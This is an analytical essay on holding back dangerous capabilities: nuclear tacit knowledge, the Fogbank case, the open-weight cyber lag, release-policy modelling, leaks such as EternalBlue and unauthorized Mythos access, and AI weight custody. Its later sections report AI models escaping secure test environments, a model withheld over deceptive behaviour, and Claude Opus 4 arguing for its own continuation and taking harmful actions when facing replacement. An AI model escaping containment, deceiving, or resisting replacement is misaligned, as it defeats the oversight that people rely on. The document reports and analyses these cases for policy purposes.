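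These comparisons are weak because they mix the time it took to design a weapon with the time it took to produce the material for it. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that making plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort. Britain may have been delayed because the skill was spread over thousands of people, of whom it had only a few, or mostly because it had to build factories. If factories were the main cause, guarding uranium and plutonium protects the world more than letting the designers retire.

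The interviews are better evidence about skill itself. American designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that these did not replace human judgement. By the mid-1990s the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast.

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude bomb reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent had. They did not claim that forgetting would make anyone safe from such a bomb. They also thought permanent disarmament was ultimately a political problem.

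Later writers have mostly asked how important tacit knowledge is. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists it with many other things a country needs, including fissile material, money, processing plants, a test site and institutions able to run a large construction project. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of skill as one part of "unmaking" a whole weapons complex. A country would also have to dismantle its network of materials and institutions and change what nuclear weapons mean to its people. Ritchie's account seems better than uninvention alone, because a state that lost its designers but kept its uranium, its laboratories and its desire for a bomb could train new designers.

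Uninventing nuclear weapons would also require every nuclear power to give up design work for roughly the length of a career, because one team that keeps practising can preserve the skill and teach it to others. As with the smallpox stocks, none of them has an obvious reason to go first.

### What it cost to relearn Fogbank

The United States has accidentally tested a small part of this argument. Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. The factories that made it in the 1980s stopped work in the 1990s, and contractors later dismantled all but a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, almost everyone who knew how to make it had by then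 retired or left, and the agency had kept few records of the process.

The NNSA foresaw the danger and made a sensible plan. It would open a new factory early enough for two years of practice, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime and develop an easier material as a fallback. But the factory opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules. The agency moved money from the pilot plant to other warheads and did less work at the plant than it had intended. It dropped the fallback material almost at once, partly because the Navy preferred Fogbank and partly because the agency was confident that it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency said that assumptions such as "we did it before so we can do it again" were often wrong.

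In March 2007 the staff found problems with the final batches. An urgent effort failed to solve them in time, so the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. GAO estimated that these problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to revive the fallback material, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians on standby. That was about 2 per cent of the $3.1 billion the agency then expected the W76 programme to cost.

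The NNSA denied that it had lost the knowledge. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that it had faced the usual problems of starting a complex process from scratch, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. The NNSA had been making good Fogbank since the spring of 2008. The Center read the audit as evidence of terrible management rather than missing expertise.

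The dates partly support this view. The factory was due to open in March 2005. It opened about a year late and was producing usable material about two years after that. Relearning took roughly as long as the agency had allowed for, and the one-year delay came from the factory opening late. But the agency needed those two years because the skill had been lost, and it had a pilot plant, national laboratories and plenty of money to help it. A country that had dismantled its whole weapons complex would have many such processes to relearn and fewer people to help. Its delay would probably run to several years, which would be valuable but far from a permanent loss of the knowledge.

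Some of the loss was also avoidable. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The Fogbank staff could probably have written down some of what they knew, but nobody made sure that they did. A holder who wants a capability to fade cannot count on everyone else being equally careless about keeping records.

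### How far behind are the open models?

Tacit knowledge gives much less protection once someone publishes a trained AI model. Training a leading model takes rare skills, but people who download the weights can use the model without those skills. For them, the wait ends when a developer releases an open-weight model that is good enough. Two groups measured that wait in 2026.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight models with the closed models that had led the field in cyberattack skills. In one test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that usually need more than ten years' experience. In the other, it had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thought would take a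 human expert about 20 hours. For each open-weight model, AISI then found the closed model with the most similar score and counted the months between their release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
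| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had put the lag at six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be closing. Price was no longer much of an obstacle either. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

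AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had only a few such networks. The networks also had no active defenders, and when a model got stuck, the testers could not always tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The biggest limitation was that GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before April 2026. That month, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and nobody could yet tell how long open models would need to repeat them.

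Epoch AI measured general ability instead, combining many benchmarks into a single score. It found that the best open-weight models released since January 2026 had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at six months to a year.

A single model's lag is much less certain than the average. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after the closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. But the range of plausible scores for each model is more than ten points wide, which exceeds the average gap. Much of that uncertainty may affect all the scores in the same way, in which case the order of the models is more certain than the ranges suggest. We also can't tell from a general score whether open models have caught up in the few abilities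 that make a model dangerous. The two groups used different methods and got similar answers, which is reassuring, but both compared models that outsiders could test. The lag behind the unreleased models inside the leading companies is probably longer.

### Was Anthropic's forecast right?

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June 2026, it predicted that within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) many other AI companies would have models in the class of Mythos Preview and could release them without safeguards against misuse. At least two other companies had such models by the start of that period.

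One was OpenAI. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete the 32-step attack. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, with their cyber safeguards switched off for the test. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. AISI had not yet reported on other companies' models, so the result does not show how OpenAI compares with Anthropic's newest work. But it is strong evidence that OpenAI had passed the level of April's Mythos Preview by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

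The other was Moonshot, which is more important here because it publishes its weights. In July its Kimi K3 was still significantly below the newest closed models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation. It completed the 32-step attack in only one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that Kimi K3 scored on a test that had defeated every publicly evaluated model at the end of 2025, but that closed models were still clearly better at keeping a long operation going.

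Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new and better-defended networks, though neither completed the hardest of AISI's networks in that comparison. No open-weight model had done as well before. Moonshot had filtered cyberattack material out of the training data, but this evidently did not stop the model from reaching that level. The weights came out in early November, just under five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. AISI concludes that this lag has broadly held since July.

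The forecast is holding up well, though the fastest rivals caught up sooner than predicted. Two companies are fewer than the "many" Anthropic forecast, and the rest of its prediction has until June to come true. But one open-weight release is enough to give the capability to anyone who can run the model. Defenders had about seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April.

Hosting a model may have shortened the time others need to match it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's technology, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. If he is right, a developer that sells access to a model also helps competitors copy it, and can avoid this only by keeping the model internal. The accusation is hard to check from outside,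 and the steady gap would also fit Moonshot simply being good at developing models.

### Who has to wait?

The lag averages four months, but there are large differences between the people waiting. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that developers often test a model for misuse without specifying who might misuse it. Zhang wants them to describe the adversary's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and patience before they begin. Judging a delay requires the same description, because withholding a model from people who already have an equivalent achieves nothing.

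Commey builds this into a mathematical model with three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as states and organised criminals, opportunists who would misuse an AI model only if it were easy to get, and defenders spread across many organisations. If a developer restricts its AI model, the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy, a distilled model or a rival's product. Each of these two groups finds one at a constant yearly rate, as in the escape-and-substitute formula for stored artifacts.

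In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. After one year, 61 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders therefore have one. The average wait is about 13 months for adversaries and about 17 for defenders.

To compare the groups over the long run, Commey adds up the time each spends with a substitute and counts later time for less, using a discount rate of 35 per cent a year. The total for each group is

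rate ÷ (0.35 × (rate + 0.35)).

This total always rises with the rate at which a group finds substitutes, so restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. At the baseline rates, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, a difference of a little over two months.

By the same figures, a public release after a year would give the capability to the 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders who still lacked it, and to nearly all opportunists, who hardly look for substitutes. The opportunists are the best reason to withhold a model even if every serious adversary already has one.

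However, a release mainly helps adversaries if defenders would find substitutes much faster. If a model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, releasing it can also add more to adversaries' capability than to defenders', even when adversaries would soon have found a substitute.

Restrictions have slowed a defender in at least one real case. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey points out that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long they delay people.

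### Which release policy comes out best?

Commey scores four policies by adding up their benefits and subtracting the harm from misuse, from attacks and, lastingly, from being unable to recall a release. All four score below zero under the baseline assumptions. Commey then rescores them under 2,048 combinations of thirteen assumptions, including how quickly substitutes appear, how much casual misuse there is and how valuable open access is.

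| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | -1.112 | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | -1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | -1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | -1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares in the last column count combinations of assumptions that Commey chose, and nobody knows how likely each combination is, so the 43.6 per cent is not the probability that companies should publish their weights. Controlled access wins in only 7.7 per cent of combinations when the ranges for the assumptions are narrower, but in 32.3 per cent when they are wider, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent. The baseline result is also close to a tie, and the winner's best head start for defenders, 1.72 years, is near the two-year maximum that Commey allowed.

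How the shares change is more informative than their size. Controlled access comes out best in 25.3 per cent of combinations in the quarter with the slowest adversaries and 12.9 per cent in the quarter with the fastest, so the speed of substitution matters. Its share varies more with casual misuse, from 2.5 per cent where such misuse is lowest to 38.2 per cent where it is highest. A company deciding whether to publish a model should therefore worry at least as much about casual misuse by people who would never have looked for a model as about how soon adversaries could get an equivalent.

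This also makes the good results for safeguarded open weights look optimistic. Commey's baseline assumes that safeguards deter 62 per cent of casual misuse, even though a skilled user can remove them. When AISI tested recent open-weight models, it found that the safeguards were hardly an obstacle. Its testers are experts, so a casual user might have more trouble, but if the models rarely refuse requests to begin with, the safeguards would deter few people.

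The second policy in the table, giving defenders a head start, works if they finish protecting their systems before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. At the baseline, defenders take about five months on average, and a seven-month head start works about 63 per cent of the time. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, and a one-year head start works only 11 per cent of the time. Extending it forever would barely help, because the adversary nearly always finds a substitute before defenders finish. Anthropic's partners had to fix their software quickly for the seven months to help much.

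Commey's model assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but Moonshot supplied both groups at once when it published Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's waits of 13 and 17 months also look too long for hacking ability in 2026 if, as recent measurements suggest, an open-weight model appears within four to seven. Commey rightly cautions that the gap between two release dates is not the time a particular group needs to put a model to use, but the gap does limit how long anyone with the right equipment has to wait for one. Adversaries can be ahead of defenders for only those few months, and after that the advantage depends on who can put the public model to work sooner.

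Getting the same capability still takes some users a while. Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital or a petty criminal could obtain. Either could instead pay a company that hosts the model, but the company might notice what the criminal was doing.

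## How well do guarded stores and restricted access hold?

A dangerous capability can also become available because the original gets out. The escape-and-substitute model used an invented rate of 0.5 per cent a year for this risk. Real figures are scarce because holders seldom publish their failures and may not know about them. The evidence comes from a few leaks that reached the press and incomplete counts of laboratory accidents.

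### Mythos Preview's first day

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to approved organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. If so, the restriction failed within hours. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source was a person familiar with the matter, who supported the account with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration.

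One member of the forum worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic heard about the group from journalists before its own monitoring detected it.

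The group's access caused no known harm. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but the public has little more than one source's word for what it did. The group reportedly still had access when the story came out. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut the group out.

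David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Sharing a model with dozens of companies is much riskier than keeping it within one small team, because each extra person with access is another possible source of a leak. To take an invented figure, if each person had a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 per cent with 50 people and about 86 per cent with 2,000.

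Lindner also said that if a chat group could get in, China already had, but this is a guess. A state has far more resources than a chat group, but one of this group's members worked for a contractor.

In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. It is unclear whether the incident prompted this condition. The expansion roughly quadrupled the number of organisations where somebody could make a mistake.

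Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that AI models under test got out of restricted environments that year, so outsiders are not the only problem.

### The exploit that the NSA kept

For more than five years, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected foreign intelligence with EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a secret flaw in Microsoft Windows. One former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal", according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald. Some officials were worried enough about a leak to discuss telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency told the company only after the tool was stolen.

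In the early years, staff needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target they used EternalBlue on, because it tended to crash the computers it attacked, which might have alerted their owners. The rule controlled how staff used the exploit but did nothing to stop anyone from taking a copy.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. The following May, it was still unclear how the group had got them. Former officials said the tools were identical to some taken by a former contractor, whom prosecutors had charged with stealing government property. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue only after the fix was out. It was a working exploit rather than just a description of the flaw, so even a novice could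 use it.

On 12 May 2017 attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was not the specific target, but some of its hospitals could not treat all their patients. The National Audit Office found that no NHS organisation had paid the ransom, but that the health department did not know how much the disruption had cost. A security researcher limited the damage that evening by activating a "kill switch" that stopped the program from locking more devices.

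Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, replied to such critics that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". A former NSA director, Keith Alexander, said that the agency told the companies concerned about 90 per cent or so of the flaws it discovered. But the remaining 10 per cent presumably include the flaws that are most useful for spying, and a flaw in widely used software is both more useful to a spy and more damaging if it leaks.

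Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought that the disclosure process had worked because Microsoft had a fix ready two months before the attack. He thought the failure was that no senior official told the public how urgent the fix was. He has a point, since anyone could have installed it. But it was available only because the NSA had learned of the theft in time. If the Shadow Brokers had published the exploit in 2014, there might have been no fix, and many American government computers would still have been running vulnerable software.

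The security expert Bruce Schneier's more basic criticism, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, was that outsiders could not tell whether every flaw went through the government's process for deciding which ones to disclose, or whether anyone reconsidered old decisions. That process began in 2010 and expanded to include other agencies in 2014, and EternalBlue stayed secret under both versions. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile*, a 2024 law journal article, uses WannaCry to illustrate the risks of buying, using and stockpiling such flaws.

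The NSA could have made EternalBlue nearly worthless at any time by telling Microsoft about the flaw, an option the keeper of a virus does not have. It kept the exploit because it received all the benefit, while much of the risk fell on people who had no say, such as patients in British hospitals. A holder in that position will probably keep dangerous things too long, however well it guards them.

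### What laboratory records show

The broadest published count of laboratory accidents involving pathogens is *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, by Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023). They counted infections of laboratory workers separately from escapes, in which a pathogen got past a barrier meant to contain it. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), extended the period covered to 2024.

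The United States and Canada publish figures based on mandatory reports. The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates every laboratory that holds listed pathogens and toxins. It counts any accident that exposes a worker as a "release", even if nothing leaves the room. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives earlier American figures. For Canada, *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts exposures, and *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes the infections that followed.

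| Place and period | Incidents | Infections of laboratory workers |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2000–2021, published reports | 16 escapes | 309, of which 8 were fatal |
| Worldwide, 2000–2024, published reports | Not directly comparable | 712 |
| United States, 2004–2010, listed agents | 639 releases | 11, none fatal |
| United States, 2024, listed agents | 273 releases, 9 losses, no thefts | None |
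| Canada, 2016–2022, all human pathogens | 361 confirmed exposures | From 9 incidents, up to 2021 |

Most of the infections are weak evidence of how well guarded stores hold. Half of those in the 2023 count involved one type of Salmonella, and 109 came from a single outbreak among students and staff at American teaching and clinical laboratories. The 16 escapes are more relevant. They include the forgotten smallpox vials, and most of the escapes made nobody ill.

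A few accidents were much worse. In 2019 a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that normally comes from livestock. Between August 2003 and April 2004, after the natural SARS epidemic had ended, the virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The Beijing escape led to 11 cases. An average obscures the main danger because the Lanzhou accident alone infected far more people than all the others in the count together.

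Deliberate theft has done less damage but is harder to estimate. In 2001 somebody sent anthrax through the US mail, infecting 22 people and killing five. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, note that access to samples in a research laboratory made the attacks possible. Congress passed stricter rules the next year, and the Federal Select Agent Program began enforcing them in 2003.

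Since then, the program has identified no illness among the general public caused by work at the laboratories it regulates. That record covers about 230 sites over 22 years, or roughly 5,000 site-years. If each site had a 0.06 per cent chance a year of making somebody outside ill, a record this clean would have only about a 5 per cent chance of occurring, so the true risk is probably lower. Even 0.06 per cent is far below the 0.5 per cent in the earlier example, but across 230 sites it would still mean one such escape about every seven years. The estimate depends on laboratories recognising and reporting any escape, and it does not cover theft or countries with weaker rules.

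### Why the counts are too low

Even mandatory reports are hard to interpret. In the United States, reported releases rose from about 91 a year in 2004–2010 to 273 in 2024, although the number of people approved to handle the material fell from 10,639 in 2010 to 8,902. Better reporting seems the most likely explanation, but the totals alone cannot rule out that laboratories have become more careless.

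Elsewhere there are often no accident reports to interpret. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* points out that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. Blacksell and colleagues relied on published papers and news stories, and warn that their count may be only "the tip of the iceberg". The later review covered just three more years but found more than twice as many infections. Accidents in those three years are unlikely to explain the whole increase, so much of it probably reflects a more thorough search.

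Manheim and Lewis found 71 high-risk incidents from 1975 to 2016, both accidental and deliberate. An earlier search of the medical literature had found only three of them. Workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing their funding and governments fear embarrassment, so most incidents became known only later, often because somebody else revealed them. The list includes the 1977–78 flu pandemic, which infected millions and which Manheim and Lewis classify as an accident of unclear origin. Any estimate of the average harm depends heavily on whether it is included.

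Later writers sometimes misreport the few figures that exist. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2026 review, gives 309 as the total for infections and escapes combined, but the original study counted 309 infections and a separate 16 escapes. The review also lists six SARS escapes, while the original study lists three.

Canada probably has the best data available, because reporting is compulsory and the number of laboratories is known, so accident rates can be calculated. Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*, found 3.8 exposure incidents per 100 active licences in 2022. Only a few per cent of exposures seem to lead to infection. But the licences cover everyday bacteria as well as dangerous viruses, so the rate for the most closely guarded stores could be quite different.

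### How well can AI companies guard their weights?

Nobody publishes comparable figures for AI. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, but that is weak evidence of good security, because a foreign intelligence service would not announce a successful theft.

In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights. They identified 38 ways of attacking a company and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Security Level 5 is meant to withstand even a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The levels describe the protection a company would need but do not grade any company's actual security.

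The companies appear to be well short of the top level. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) calls for a national effort to reach it, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to write a standard for it. The first version of such a standard focuses on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as constructing suitable buildings and buying hardware. A company that decides to protect a dangerous model from states only after training it has therefore started too late. It could still keep out ordinary criminals, who are much more numerous.

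Guarding the weights also doesn't protect what the staff know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion study RAND published in July 2026, found 44 ways in which algorithmic insights could leak. These insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Unlike weights, they are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and somebody can give one away in a brief conversation. In the escape-and-substitute model, protecting weights lowers the escape rate, while protecting insights lowers the rate at which rivals find a substitute. A company that protects only the weights may keep its model safe while others learn how to build the same thing.

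Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels for insights too. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary business security. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication, perhaps with government help. These restrictions would slow research and drive away some staff, so a company will be reluctant to adopt them if its competitors don't. Under the proposal, each organisation decides which insights deserve such protection. That is reasonable for trade secrets, but a company has less reason to pay to protect everyone else, as the NSA's handling of EternalBlue suggests.

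### What sound custody involves

The American rules for dangerous pathogens are the most complete working example of guarded storage. Under them, the regulator has a list of what each site holds, who may handle it, what they plan to do with it and where. Inspectors visit each site before it can start work, and they carried out 196 inspections in 2024. A site must get permission before it transfers anything and must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

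A laboratory can notice that something is missing only if it has a list of what it should hold. The nine losses in 2024 were cases in which a laboratory could not account for something. The forgotten smallpox vials and the CIA's toxin were not on the relevant inventories, so nobody noticed anything wrong for years.

The rules also make it possible to reduce the number of stores. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 sites gave up their registration. Each had to prove with documents that it had destroyed its listed material or transferred it to another registered site. These documents are far better than the records the Pentagon could find for its laboratory toxins in 1975, but they would still omit any sample that had been forgotten.

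A laboratory cannot grant access on its own. The FBI checks the records of everyone who applies, and each approval lasts three years. In 2024 it identified 18 people who were legally barred. The most common reason, which applied to seven of them, was being in the country unlawfully. The check is useful, but it is unlikely to catch a respected scientist with no record who decides to steal something. Approving fewer people reduces that risk, as the arithmetic for Mythos Preview shows.

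Outside inspection adds risk, because inspectors and evaluators need access too. According to SiliconANGLE, the contractor through which people reached Mythos Preview was doing evaluation work. That is a reason to hold evaluators to the same rules as staff, but they are still worth having because a company that nobody checks can hide its failures.

A site typically has to apply to renew its registration at least every three years. The two smallpox laboratories, by contrast, have kept their stocks by default each time the World Health Assembly failed to agree on a date for destruction.

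### Who decides what stays secret?

These rules govern physical material. No similar system covers unpublished AI research, where a team can declare a result too dangerous to share. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposed one. Navaie accepts that researchers must sometimes withhold information, but warns that without a proper procedure, the exception for information hazards "risks becoming a cover for selective opacity". A company could use it to hide an embarrassing result or keep a commercial advantage. Keim had raised a similar concern about withholding the botulinum sequence.

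Under the proposal, a committee would have to sign a written justification with five parts:

- who could misuse the artifact, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction, controlled access or some other measure would reduce the danger
- how much to disclose, from full publication to delayed release
- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision

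The committee would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. If the knowledge was proprietary, a company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team, but claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named external reviewer. Research used to justify releasing a model would go to a standing committee that keeps minutes. A public log would list the members who signed, the type of material withheld and the review date, but not the material itself. Anyone could challenge the decision, and at least half of the members hearing the challenge would have to be new.

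Naming the reviewers is probably the most useful part, because somebody would then have to defend the decision. It would also be a large change, because outside checking is not yet routine. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was very small and coded by one person, and the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent.

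The public log could create an attention hazard, because adversaries could learn from it that something worth stealing exists. An entry for a broad category such as "attack prompts" would add little to what they already assume, but one for a rare or surprising discovery could draw their attention, and the committee might need to delay it or make it vaguer.

A more serious weakness is that Navaie would treat an incomplete form as a reason not to approve the restriction. This guards against poorly justified secrecy, but something dangerous could be published because a committee had not finished its paperwork. It would be safer to keep the material restricted for a short, fixed period while the committee completes the form, and to require a fresh decision if it misses the deadline.

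## Should a dangerous AI model be deleted or kept?

A company that refuses to release a model, or limits it to a few approved users, still has the weights and must decide whether to keep them. Companies seldom announce that decision. Journalists describe a model as "scrapped" or "pulled" when, as far as outsiders can tell, the company has deleted nothing.

### Three different acts

If a company doesn't release a model, the public can't use it, but the company's staff may still run it. If the company switches the model off, nobody can run it until the company switches it back on. Deleting the weights is the only one of these steps that the company can't reverse without training the model again.

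When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it decided not to release the model (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). OpenAI planned to keep using the base model, but it does not appear to have said what would happen to the finished model's weights.

The US government had Claude Fable 5 pulled in June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*), and Anthropic could bring it back in July because it still had the weights. OpenAI imposed three pauses that summer and autumn. It first paused staff access to an internal model built for long tasks. After the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability, it paused some training for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It paused training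 again in September because its AI agents had escaped from a secure test environment a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). In October it announced that it would cut off frontier models' internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

| Case | What happened | What the developer said about the weights |
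|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3, January 2026 | Retired, though some users kept access | Will preserve them |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Switched off, then restored | Covered by the same promise |
| OpenAI's internal long-task model, by July 2026 | Staff access paused | No known statement |
| OpenAI's training runs, August and September 2026 | Paused | No known statement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not released | Would reuse the base model; no known statement on the finished one |
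| Everalbum's face recognition, 2021 | Regulator ordered deletion | Had to swear that it had deleted them |

No AI company is publicly known to have deleted a leading model because it was dangerous, though one could have done so quietly. The only public promise a leading developer has made about what happens to its model weights in the long term is to keep them.

### Anthropic's promise

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all models it releases to the public, and of all models it uses significantly inside the company from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as the company does. Anthropic gave four reasons in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025).

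The first is how models behave when they face replacement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it learned that it would be replaced, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred to use ethical means, but when it had none, it took harmful actions. Anthropic hopes that models will be less inclined to do this if retirement is less final.

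That may be right, but the announcement cites no experiment showing that such a promise changes what models do. The scenarios were about a model being taken offline and replaced, and Anthropic still does both under the promise. In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that if people adopt a policy because the alternative might provoke an AI into doing something dangerous, they should not have built that AI. This is a good argument against building such models, but it doesn't help a company that already has one.

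The second reason is that some users are attached to particular models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought the older model back in response to the outcry. The third reason is that researchers still have a lot to learn by comparing old models with new ones.

The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Simon Willison, who later defended the restrictions on Mythos Preview, dismissed this as science fiction and called current models "a stateless bag of floating point numbers". But he was entirely in favour of archiving the weights, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. People can therefore disagree about model welfare and still support the same policy. If models do turn out to have such preferences or experiences,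 a company that has kept the weights can still do something about it.

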